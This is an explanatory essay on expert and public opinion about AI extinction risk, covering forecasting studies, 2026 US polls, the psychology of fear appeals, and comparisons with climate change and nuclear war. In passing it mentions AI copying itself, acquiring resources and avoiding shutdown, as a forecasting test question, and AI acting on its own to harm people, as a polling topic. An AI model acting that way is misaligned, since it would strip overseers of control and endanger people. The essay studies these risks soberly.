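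Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Some respondents therefore held both opinions, and the clusters did not split the profession into worried and unworried camps.

The least concerned respondents also knew least about the concepts used in AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts. That may help, but low concern could also be the cause of the unfamiliarity, because people who find a worry implausible have little reason to study it. The survey had too few replies to show what most experts think.

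*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) examined arguments instead of opinions. It used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the premises behind each, from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models were then used to pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

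| Type of root disagreement about existential risk | Share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about current technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

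Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. About three-quarters of the conclusions also relied on at least one premise that the speaker left unstated and the models had to supply. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the extraction was probably sound. If the researchers are right about the disagreements, evidence could reduce most of them.

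### When sceptics and worriers talk

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks to test whether discussion would narrow the gap (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Half were specialists concerned about AI. The other half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. At the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Koçak and colleagues note that this study, like theirs, traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes rather than to moral values.

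The participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They estimated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such an outcome would occur.

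Superforecasters have a strong general record, but they have underestimated AI progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Specialists in AI and other risks gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to give the sceptics' short-term forecasts of AI progress less weight, though it does not show that their estimate for 2100 is too low.

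### Pascal's mugging

Some critics compare warnings of extinction to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep this promise is one in a quadrillion, so the mugger promises more. If the wallet holds ten coins, a reward worth more than ten quadrillion coins makes handing it over a good bet on average. Anyone who always chooses by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability can be robbed this way if the promised reward is large enough.

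An argument about AI can work in the same way. Someone might put the chance of extinction at one in ten billion but expect 10,000 trillion people to live in the future. Multiplying the two gives a million expected deaths, which seems to justify a huge effort against a danger that almost certainly does not exist. Most people rightly distrust that reasoning, because nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably and the conclusion depends entirely on the huge number of future people.

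A 10% risk would justify a large effort even if nobody counted future generations. People insure their homes against fire although fewer than one home in a hundred burns in a typical year, and nobody considers that unreasonable. A sceptic can still reply that the true chance is far below 10%, but that is a disagreement about the evidence, not about how to act on a 10% risk.

The puzzle can return when one person decides how much to contribute. If a $1,000 donation lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, it would save, on average, less than a hundredth of a life among people now alive. To present the donation as good value, a fundraiser would have to count the 10,000 trillion future people again. A government that could lower the risk from 10% to 9% would not need to count them, because it would save, on average, 83 million of the people now alive.

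## What the public believes after the warnings

Experts' estimates of the risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Polls of the American public look almost as inconsistent, but their results could describe the same public, because people can be concerned about something they think improbable, or think something likely and still care more about food prices. In 2026, one pollster found that 73% of adults were concerned about human survival. Another found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and only 6% in that second poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

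### Concern, likelihood and priority

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those asked, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Because "could potentially" leaves the probability open, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be somewhat concerned. The combined 73% are therefore best understood as people who do not dismiss the danger.

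In an online survey by Public First for Politico on 13–15 September, 17% of respondents considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The poll measured how big people thought the risk was, not how frightened they felt, so it does not support the word "terrified" in that headline. When YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked Americans in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 23% chose "scared".

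The 27% comes from a poll of registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine. Jain (2026) discusses the poll in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The figure is lower than the 37% who saw at least a significant risk in September, but this does not show that opinion moved over the summer, because a risk can be significant without being likely and registered voters differ from adults in general.

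In an earlier survey, YouGov asked more broadly about the end of the human race through any technology. The table's sample size and dates come from YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026).

| Poll | When | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
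| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI will cause extinction | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Priorities are harder to measure, because people call nearly every problem important when asked about one at a time. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated the environment and economic growth as highly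 important.

The Argument asked voters to choose their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not choose AI. About 2% thought extinction likely and did choose it, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Voters as a whole chose AI almost as often, so expecting extinction apparently did very little to make AI a political priority.

Other questions that made people choose give similar results. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and the most common answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether economic disruption or a loss of human control over AI worried them more, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

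Poll results depend on who is asked as much as on how the question is worded. The Center for AI Safety said in a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of American voters agreed. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement the following year.

### Whom people fear and what they want done

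Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse worried more people, by 52% to 33%. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Quinnipiac result therefore gives critics of the extinction warnings no evidence that people are unafraid of autonomous machines.

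Few people trust the companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This distrust predated September. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were promoting AI partly to give themselves more power.

People can distrust executives and still believe that their warnings are sincere. About half of the Politico respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. If both September polls describe the same public, at least 24% of Americans distrust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere. These views are compatible, since someone who builds a machine he believes could kill everyone may seem both honest and reckless.

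Support for a halt depends on the alternatives that pollsters offer. Politico offered two options, and respondents preferred pausing to continuing by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS also found that Americans wanted AI slowed, not stopped. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reported that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. People who want slower development can choose "pause" when the only alternative is to continue, so Quinnipiac's lower figure is the better guide to how many want a complete stop.

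### Before and after 8 September

The best way to measure the effect of September's alarm would have been to ask similar people the same question about extinction just before and just after Coxon's resignation, but such data are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs* reports that most surveys of opinion on AI cover a single moment and that few pollsters repeat their questions for long. The comparisons below use broader questions. The early 2026 figures come from a Quinnipiac University Poll trend report (2026), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The longer trend comes from Pew Research Center (2026).

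| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August 2023, then little change to June 2026 |
| AI will be bad for the United States (Annenberg) | 42% in February–March 2026 | 39% in June–July 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% in February 2026 | 64% in October 2026 |

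Only Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after 8 September, and its result barely changed. But the question was about daily life, so someone who had just begun to fear extinction in the 2030s could still expect AI to be useful at work next week and would have no reason to answer differently.

The near-identical figures on speed are weaker evidence than they appear. Pew recorded 16% of people as not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose a speed. Excluding the unsure would raise Pew's figure to 75%. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in May, so differences between pollsters are as large as any change over the year.

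Some evidence suggests that the alarm in September raised concern. YouGov headlined its poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. The alarm most likely made more people worry about AI's dangers without changing their general opinion of the technology, which was already poor.

The largest change in the table is the rise in 2023 in the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI. Between December 2022 and August 2023, millions of people tried ChatGPT, and researchers published their open letters on AI's dangers. Pew's figures cannot separate the effects of the two. The share then stayed at about half for the next three years.

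Opinion also shifted in 2026 before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI had worsened after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and the summer, so its figures are unusually good evidence of real changes of mind. Their view of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, but opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% of all respondents. The public had therefore turned against part of the industry well before extinction became front-page news.

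### How the fear became partisan

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Academic surveys had found little partisanship about AI as recently as February 2025. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate scientists on qualities such as honesty, caution and usefulness. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists, but only 7% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Liberals rated AI scientists slightly higher than conservatives did. The ratings do not measure fear of extinction, but they make it unlikely that liberals had long been hostile to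 the whole field.

By early 2026, Democrats had become more worried than Republicans. In YouGov's survey of February and March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. This gap opened before Coxon's post and before President Trump called the danger a hoax, though both may have widened it. In the poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans.

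Other questions divide the parties much less. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Equal shares of both groups were almost certain of disaster. Even Trump voters favoured a pause, by 44% to 40%. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly.

Conservative concern did not fall below its 2023 level, but Trump's posts may have kept it from rising as liberal concern did. The choice of messenger may matter too. In message tests over the summer, the consultancy Engagious (2026) told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The September headlines also relied on the authority of industry insiders, so they probably had a similarly uneven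 effect.

Engagious also found that people supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A politician who wants stricter rules for AI may therefore not need to persuade voters that AI could cause one.

### The Harvard event

Polls rarely show what changed people's minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tried to measure the effect of hearing the argument for doom in person. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

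About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

That 20-point jump exaggerates how much people changed. The researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median rose from 50% to 70% when the middle answer moved up one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

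The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Its starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development. Such an audience cannot show how the general public would respond. People who choose to attend such a talk may be easier to persuade than most, but those who already put the risk at 90% cannot raise their estimate much.

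A control group would have helped to show why the answers changed. The organisers could have sent a random half of the volunteers to a talk on another subject and surveyed both groups twice. Some people may have changed their answer simply because they thought about the question again. But careless second answers should fall about as often as they rise, so they do not easily explain 29 increases and 6 decreases. Something about the evening almost certainly raised people's answers. It may have been the argument, or the wish to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have played a part, and Soares had an obvious interest in the result.

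Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. But the researchers asked about previous knowledge only after the event. People who had just heard many persuasive new arguments might well have decided that they had known little before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

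The study also cannot show whether the change lasted, because nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later. The increase is consistent with the modest effect Hoes and Gilardi found in their headline experiments.

### Outside the United States

Americans are more uneasy about AI than people in most other countries. In spring 2025 Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The median share who were more concerned was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. The question was not about extinction, but the results are a reason not to treat American polls as the opinion of the world.

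British opinion seems closer to American opinion. After the September warnings, YouGov reported that *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. In May, when YouGov used an automated interviewer to ask people in Britain open questions about AI, 32% mentioned misuse, such as fraud, crime and deepfakes, without being prompted. Misuse was also the top worry in Quinnipiac's American poll. Still, the British government's DSIT survey for 2025–26 found that 56% of adults used systems that produce humanlike text or speech.

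### Why people who fear AI go on using it

Americans' use of AI grew quickly while their concern about it stayed high. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults using AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. The growth may have paused since then. In Annenberg's surveys, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in spring 2026 to 16% in the summer. The fall was steepest among people under 30, so the summer holidays may explain part of it.

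In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who didn't use AI expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative Americans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), a survey of 5,154 adults, found that confidence in AI appears to grow much faster with use than knowledge of it does.

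About 65% of Americans used AI at least occasionally and 63% saw at least a moderate risk, so if YouGov's spring survey and the September poll are both accurate, at least 28% did both. The polls don't prove that anyone who uses AI is almost certain it will destroy humanity. The 17% who held that belief in September could all be among the 26% who said in spring that they never used AI, though that is unlikely.

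People who say they fear AI but keep using chatbots may still be sincere. Cancelling a subscription means giving up a useful tool without noticeably lowering the risk of extinction. Many people who worry about climate change drive to work for the same reason. Someone can also fear a future superintelligence and consider today's chatbots safe, as Hubinger does.

People are also more likely to expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally. In the same YouGov survey, 46% expected it to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. A danger to society gives a person less reason to change a habit than a danger to their own family does, although extinction would also kill their family.

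Many of the people who tell pollsters that AI might end humanity may not hold that belief firmly. In the spring of 2026, YouGov asked how well AI could do various jobs compared with professionals, now and in ten years' time. 34% thought it was already better at creating software, and 37% thought it would be by 2036. For scientific research the figures were 26% and 28%. Anyone who expects so little progress has no obvious reason to fear a superintelligence. Perhaps some respondents feel a general unease about AI and choose the answer that expresses it. However, the Future of Life Institute found that a majority expected somebody to build superhuman AI eventually, so people may accept the general idea without applying it to particular jobs.

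Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change very quickly. He compares the issue to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. If fear of AI works the same way, the 6% who named AI as a top issue in June are a poor guide to how people would vote after a serious accident.

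## What predictions of catastrophe do to hope and to action

Someone who becomes convinced that AI may end humanity could join a campaign, stop reading the news or put off having children. Polls of belief don't measure what people then do. Psychologists have studied reactions to frightening messages since the 1950s, but mostly messages about smoking, disease and, more recently, climate change. Not all of their findings apply to AI.

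### Hope and optimism

In the psychologist C. R. Snyder's theory, a hopeful person has a goal, can think of a route to it and feels able to take that route. The psychologists Michael Scheier and Charles Carver defined optimism as a general expectation that good things will happen rather than bad ones, whoever brings them about.

Hope and optimism usually go together. *Distinguishing Hope and Optimism* (Bryant and Cvengros, 2004) compared people's answers to standard questionnaires and found a correlation of 0.80 between the two traits, which means they share almost two-thirds of their variation. Hope was more closely related to people's confidence in their own abilities, and optimism to a habit of looking for the good side of a problem.

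People can respond to a prediction of extinction with optimism but not hope, or the reverse. Someone who assumes that engineers will fix the problem, and sees nothing they could do themselves, is optimistic but has no hope in Snyder's sense. A campaigner who thinks disaster more likely than not, but has a plan and feels able to carry it out, has hope without much optimism.

Snyder's theory works best for personal goals. Leshem and Halperin wanted a definition that also covers outcomes beyond a person's control. They study Israelis and Palestinians, and noticed that some surveys had found great hope for peace and others almost none. Some respondents had apparently reported how much they wished for peace, and others how likely they thought it was. Leshem and Halperin therefore measure wishes and expectations separately in *Introducing the Bidimensional Model of Hope and its conceptual and methodological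 utilities* (2024).

Warnings about AI probably do little to change how much people want humanity to survive, but they can lower people's expectation that it will. If listeners also learn from a warning about a useful step they had not thought of, they can become less optimistic and more hopeful at the same time. Pollsters who ask only how "hopeful" people feel about AI would miss this combination.

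### Witte's model of fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the best-known model of how such messages work. As Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes it, a listener goes through these steps:

1. The listener judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
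2. If the threat seems serious, the listener becomes afraid and judges efficacy, meaning whether an effective response exists and whether they can carry it out.
3. If efficacy seems to outweigh the threat, the listener tries to control the danger, for example by using sunscreen to prevent skin cancer.
4. If the threat seems to outweigh efficacy, the listener tries to control the fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or reject the message as manipulation.

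In this model, the size of the threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they act or avoid thinking about the threat. Making a message more frightening therefore helps only up to the point where people with moderate confidence in the remedy give up on it. People with no confidence in the remedy give up at once.

Witte illustrates the first step with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In 1988 American health officials advised about 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people used them because they did not think their own homes were at risk. Nuclear accidents and fallout are the opposite case, because the threat is great but people can do little about it. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure people that their countries' reactors were safe. When pollsters asked people living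 near two French nuclear sites what they wanted to know, only 11% chose the risk of an accident, while 40% chose the measures that would protect them if one happened.

A small experiment at Yale shows how much a concrete request can matter. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students frightening or milder booklets about tetanus, all of which recommended a vaccination. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked and advice on fitting a visit into their week. About 28% of the students given the map and advice went for the injection, compared with 3% of the others. How frightening the booklet was made no difference to how many went. The students presumably already knew where the health centre was, so the map mostly helped those who intended to go to plan a visit.

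### "Everyone will die unless AI is stopped"

This message describes the greatest possible harm and includes every listener among the victims. Anyone who believes it will be afraid, so in Witte's model their reaction depends on what they think they can do about it. The table gives the model's predictions, not experimental results, for four versions of the message.

| Request added to the message | Can an ordinary reader do it? | Would it work? | Predicted reaction |
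|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Denial, avoidance or despair |
| "Governments must agree to halt AI" | No | Perhaps, if they all complied | Agreement, but little action |
| "Cancel your chatbot subscription" | Yes | Hardly | A brief effort, then doubt |
| "Ring your representative this week about this bill" | Yes | Only if many others ring too | Action, if the reader expects others to join in |

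Yudkowsky's TIME article belongs in the second row because it calls only for government action, which leaves a reader who accepts the whole argument with nothing to do. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book went further and asked people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others made the same pledge. Nobody would have to march alone, so the pledge is a clever answer to the problem in the last row.

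The same warning can also affect people differently. Coxon's post did not tell the public what to do, but it was mainly for researchers at AI companies, who can refuse work, ask for conditions or resign. They can do far more in response than a schoolteacher who reads the same post.

In Witte's model, "angry protests" by a reactor's neighbours are a way of controlling fear, as denial is. That makes some sense for diseases that people can prevent themselves. But if only governments can remove a danger, protesting may be the most practical thing an ordinary person can do about it. A researcher who classed it with denial would then be wrong about who was responding sensibly.

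### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment one group received a fear appeal and a comparison group received a less frightening message or none. The researchers measured how far people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved in the recommended direction.

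The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so an average person who received the fear appeal was closer to what it recommended than about 61% of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would have been 50%. This is a modest but useful result for a leaflet or a short film.

| Type of fear appeal | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
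| Told people that they could act or that acting would work | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Did not tell them this | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Asked for a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Asked for repeated actions, such as regular exercise | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

These results support Witte's milder claim, that fear appeals work better when they include efficacy statements, but count against his stronger claim, that fear appeals backfire without them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals did harm on average. The last row suggests that making a moderately frightening message more frightening doesn't increase its effect, but this estimate comes from only 21 samples and has a wide interval.

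Campaigners should be careful about taking comfort from this. Leaving out a statement about efficacy does not make people feel helpless. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet with no advice still knows that quitting is possible and helps, but few people have similar knowledge about superintelligence. In Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella's experiment on smokers, which the analysis includes, a threat with a strong efficacy message had an effect of 0.81 on people's intentions, while a threat with a weak one had no effect. A much smaller study of bulimia found that a threat with a weak efficacy message backfired.

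More than 80% of the samples concerned health. Only 13 dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24. The comparison between messages with and without efficacy statements is also a correlation, even though each study was an experiment, because the studies being compared differed in other ways. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

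Vividness doesn't guarantee action either. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people use an AI to help write a story about their own lives. In one experiment, the story was set after cuts to science funding had delayed the writer's medical appointment by 14 months. In another, it was set after a cyberattack had disabled satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one's own made the risk feel closer by a similar amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it raised support for policies to address the risk by only 0.16 standard deviations in the first, compared with 0.54 in the second. The researchers think science funding is the more polarising subject, which could explain the difference, but they also changed the questions between experiments. The passage in Yudkowsky's TIME article about a young girl losing her first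 tooth may similarly make extinction feel close without changing what a reader wants the government to do.

### Climate change

The largest study of young people's fears for the future is about climate change. Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 in each of ten countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and the United States. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Three-quarters found the future frightening, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed" and 39% were hesitant to have children.

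Hickman and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they cannot show that climate change, or what people had read about it, caused the distress. An anxious person may worry more about the climate and also sleep badly for other reasons. Distress was greater among those who thought their government was failing or had betrayed them, but this is also only a correlation. People can also believe in doom without planning their lives around it. At least 17% of the respondents thought humanity was doomed but were not hesitant to have children.

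Anxiety does not seem to stop most people from acting. Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries for *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*. People who were more anxious about the climate reported worse mental wellbeing in 31 countries. They also did more for the environment in 24 and were more involved in activism in 12. These results are also correlations, and activists may become anxious because of what they learn while campaigning.

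*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches in an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts about the climate increased sharing of information on social media the most, by 12%. But none of the approaches made participants do more of a tedious online task that had real trees planted, and several made them do less. If AI is similar, a frightening post may be shared widely but lead to very little work on the problem.

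### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is closer to the AI case, because individuals can do almost nothing to protect themselves and have to rely on governments. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), a review of surveys, the psychologist Susan Fiske found that the typical American expected to die in such a war, seldom worried about it, supported a freeze on nuclear weapons and did nothing to bring one about. Activists were more likely to believe that political action could work, as Witte's model predicts, although taking part in a movement may also have strengthened that belief.

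Fear of nuclear war sometimes led to action. The share of American high-school seniors who often worried about nuclear war rose about fourfold between the mid-1970s and 1982. In June 1982, around a million people gathered in New York with a simple demand, a freeze on nuclear weapons. The following year, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the film or the protests contributed to the treaty, since a new Soviet leader had also come to power.

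In a 1990 comparison of about twenty countries, the economist Joel Slemrod found that private saving was around four percentage points lower where the share of people expecting a world war was ten points higher. People who doubt that they will live to retire have less reason to save. But the sample was small, and the countries differ in many ways besides their fear of war.

### Where the comparisons fail

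People can do many small things about climate change, and each helps slightly, because two degrees of warming is better than three. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a danger with no such degrees, in which a treaty that stops nine AI companies out of ten achieves nothing. People who think AI can do varying degrees of harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can offer their listeners many more chances of partial success.

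People have seen floods and photographs of Hiroshima, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, which may make the danger easier to put out of mind. Unlike climate change and nuclear weapons, AI is also a pleasant, helpful assistant that people use at work every day. Their experience with it can seem to contradict the warning, whether or not it really does.

The timing also differs, because climate scientists speak of decades, which leaves time to recover from a period of despair. If Hubinger or Christiano is right about how soon AI could become dangerous, a public that spent three years in denial would have lost most of its chance to act.

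### What people say they fear and hope for

Direct evidence on AI is much weaker. For *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They reported that 96% feared death in connection with AI and 93% were anxious about meaninglessness. Journalists could easily exaggerate these figures into a mental health crisis.

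The study can't show that AI caused the participants' anxiety about death. The researchers recruited people through social media and gave them a general questionnaire about death, guilt and the meaning of life, adding a phrase about recent AI development to each statement. No comparison group answered without the phrase, so nobody knows how many participants would have been just as anxious anyway. Nearly half of them said they were not aware of recent AI such as ChatGPT. According to the published table, 82% of participants answered "no" to "I know life has meaning", which is so unlikely that it suggests either a coding error or widespread confusion about the questions.

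In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) used an interactive website to ask 330 people, chosen to resemble the American population, open questions about their hopes and fears for AI. They compared the answers with Time magazine's interviews with 100 influential people in AI. The public worried about AI getting out of control and saw only a few benefits, while the influential people saw many and talked more about regulation. Among the interviewees, academics and younger people were closer to the public than billionaires were.

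The two groups had answered different questions, since magazine interviews with company founders tend to be about their companies. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that the influential people talk about regulation to draw attention away from making money, but this is a guess about motive. The finding that the public reported few hopes is more useful, because in Snyder's theory a person cannot be hopeful without a goal.

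Stories about AI may be part of the reason. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, who complained that stories present AI as either a threat or a cure for everything. They wanted stories about what people might want from AI in everyday life, such as help with care for the elderly or with a garden. These were impressions rather than a count of stories, and they predate ChatGPT. Still, someone who knows only that AI might kill everyone or save everyone has been given no particular goal to work towards.

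### Study, work, savings and children

Some people have changed their lives because they expect a catastrophe. In 2025 Forbes reported on a student who worried about not living long enough to graduate, left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and went to work for the Center for AI Safety. Soares told The Atlantic the same year that he had stopped saving for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around". In the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, a speaker mentions people working on AI risk who do not expect their children to reach high school.

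These people either work on the danger or chose to enter the field, so they are weak evidence about young people in general. The student's decision also does not look like despair. Leaving a degree to work against a danger is, in Witte's terms, a way of controlling it, even if the student is mistaken about the danger. Giving up on a pension is harder to classify. It would be reasonable for someone as certain as Soares, but at a 10% chance of extinction it would be a bad mistake, because it would leave a 90% chance of growing old without the money.

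Most surveys of young people ask about AI's effect on jobs rather than the risk of catastrophe. In the Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Fear of unemployment and fear of extinction are reasons for different plans. A student who expects AI to take over office work might train as an electrician, but that would not protect them from extinction. A survey that asks only whether "AI" has affected someone's plans therefore can't separate the two fears. A rise in the number of young people who hesitate to have children could just as well be due to the cost of rent.

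### Political action

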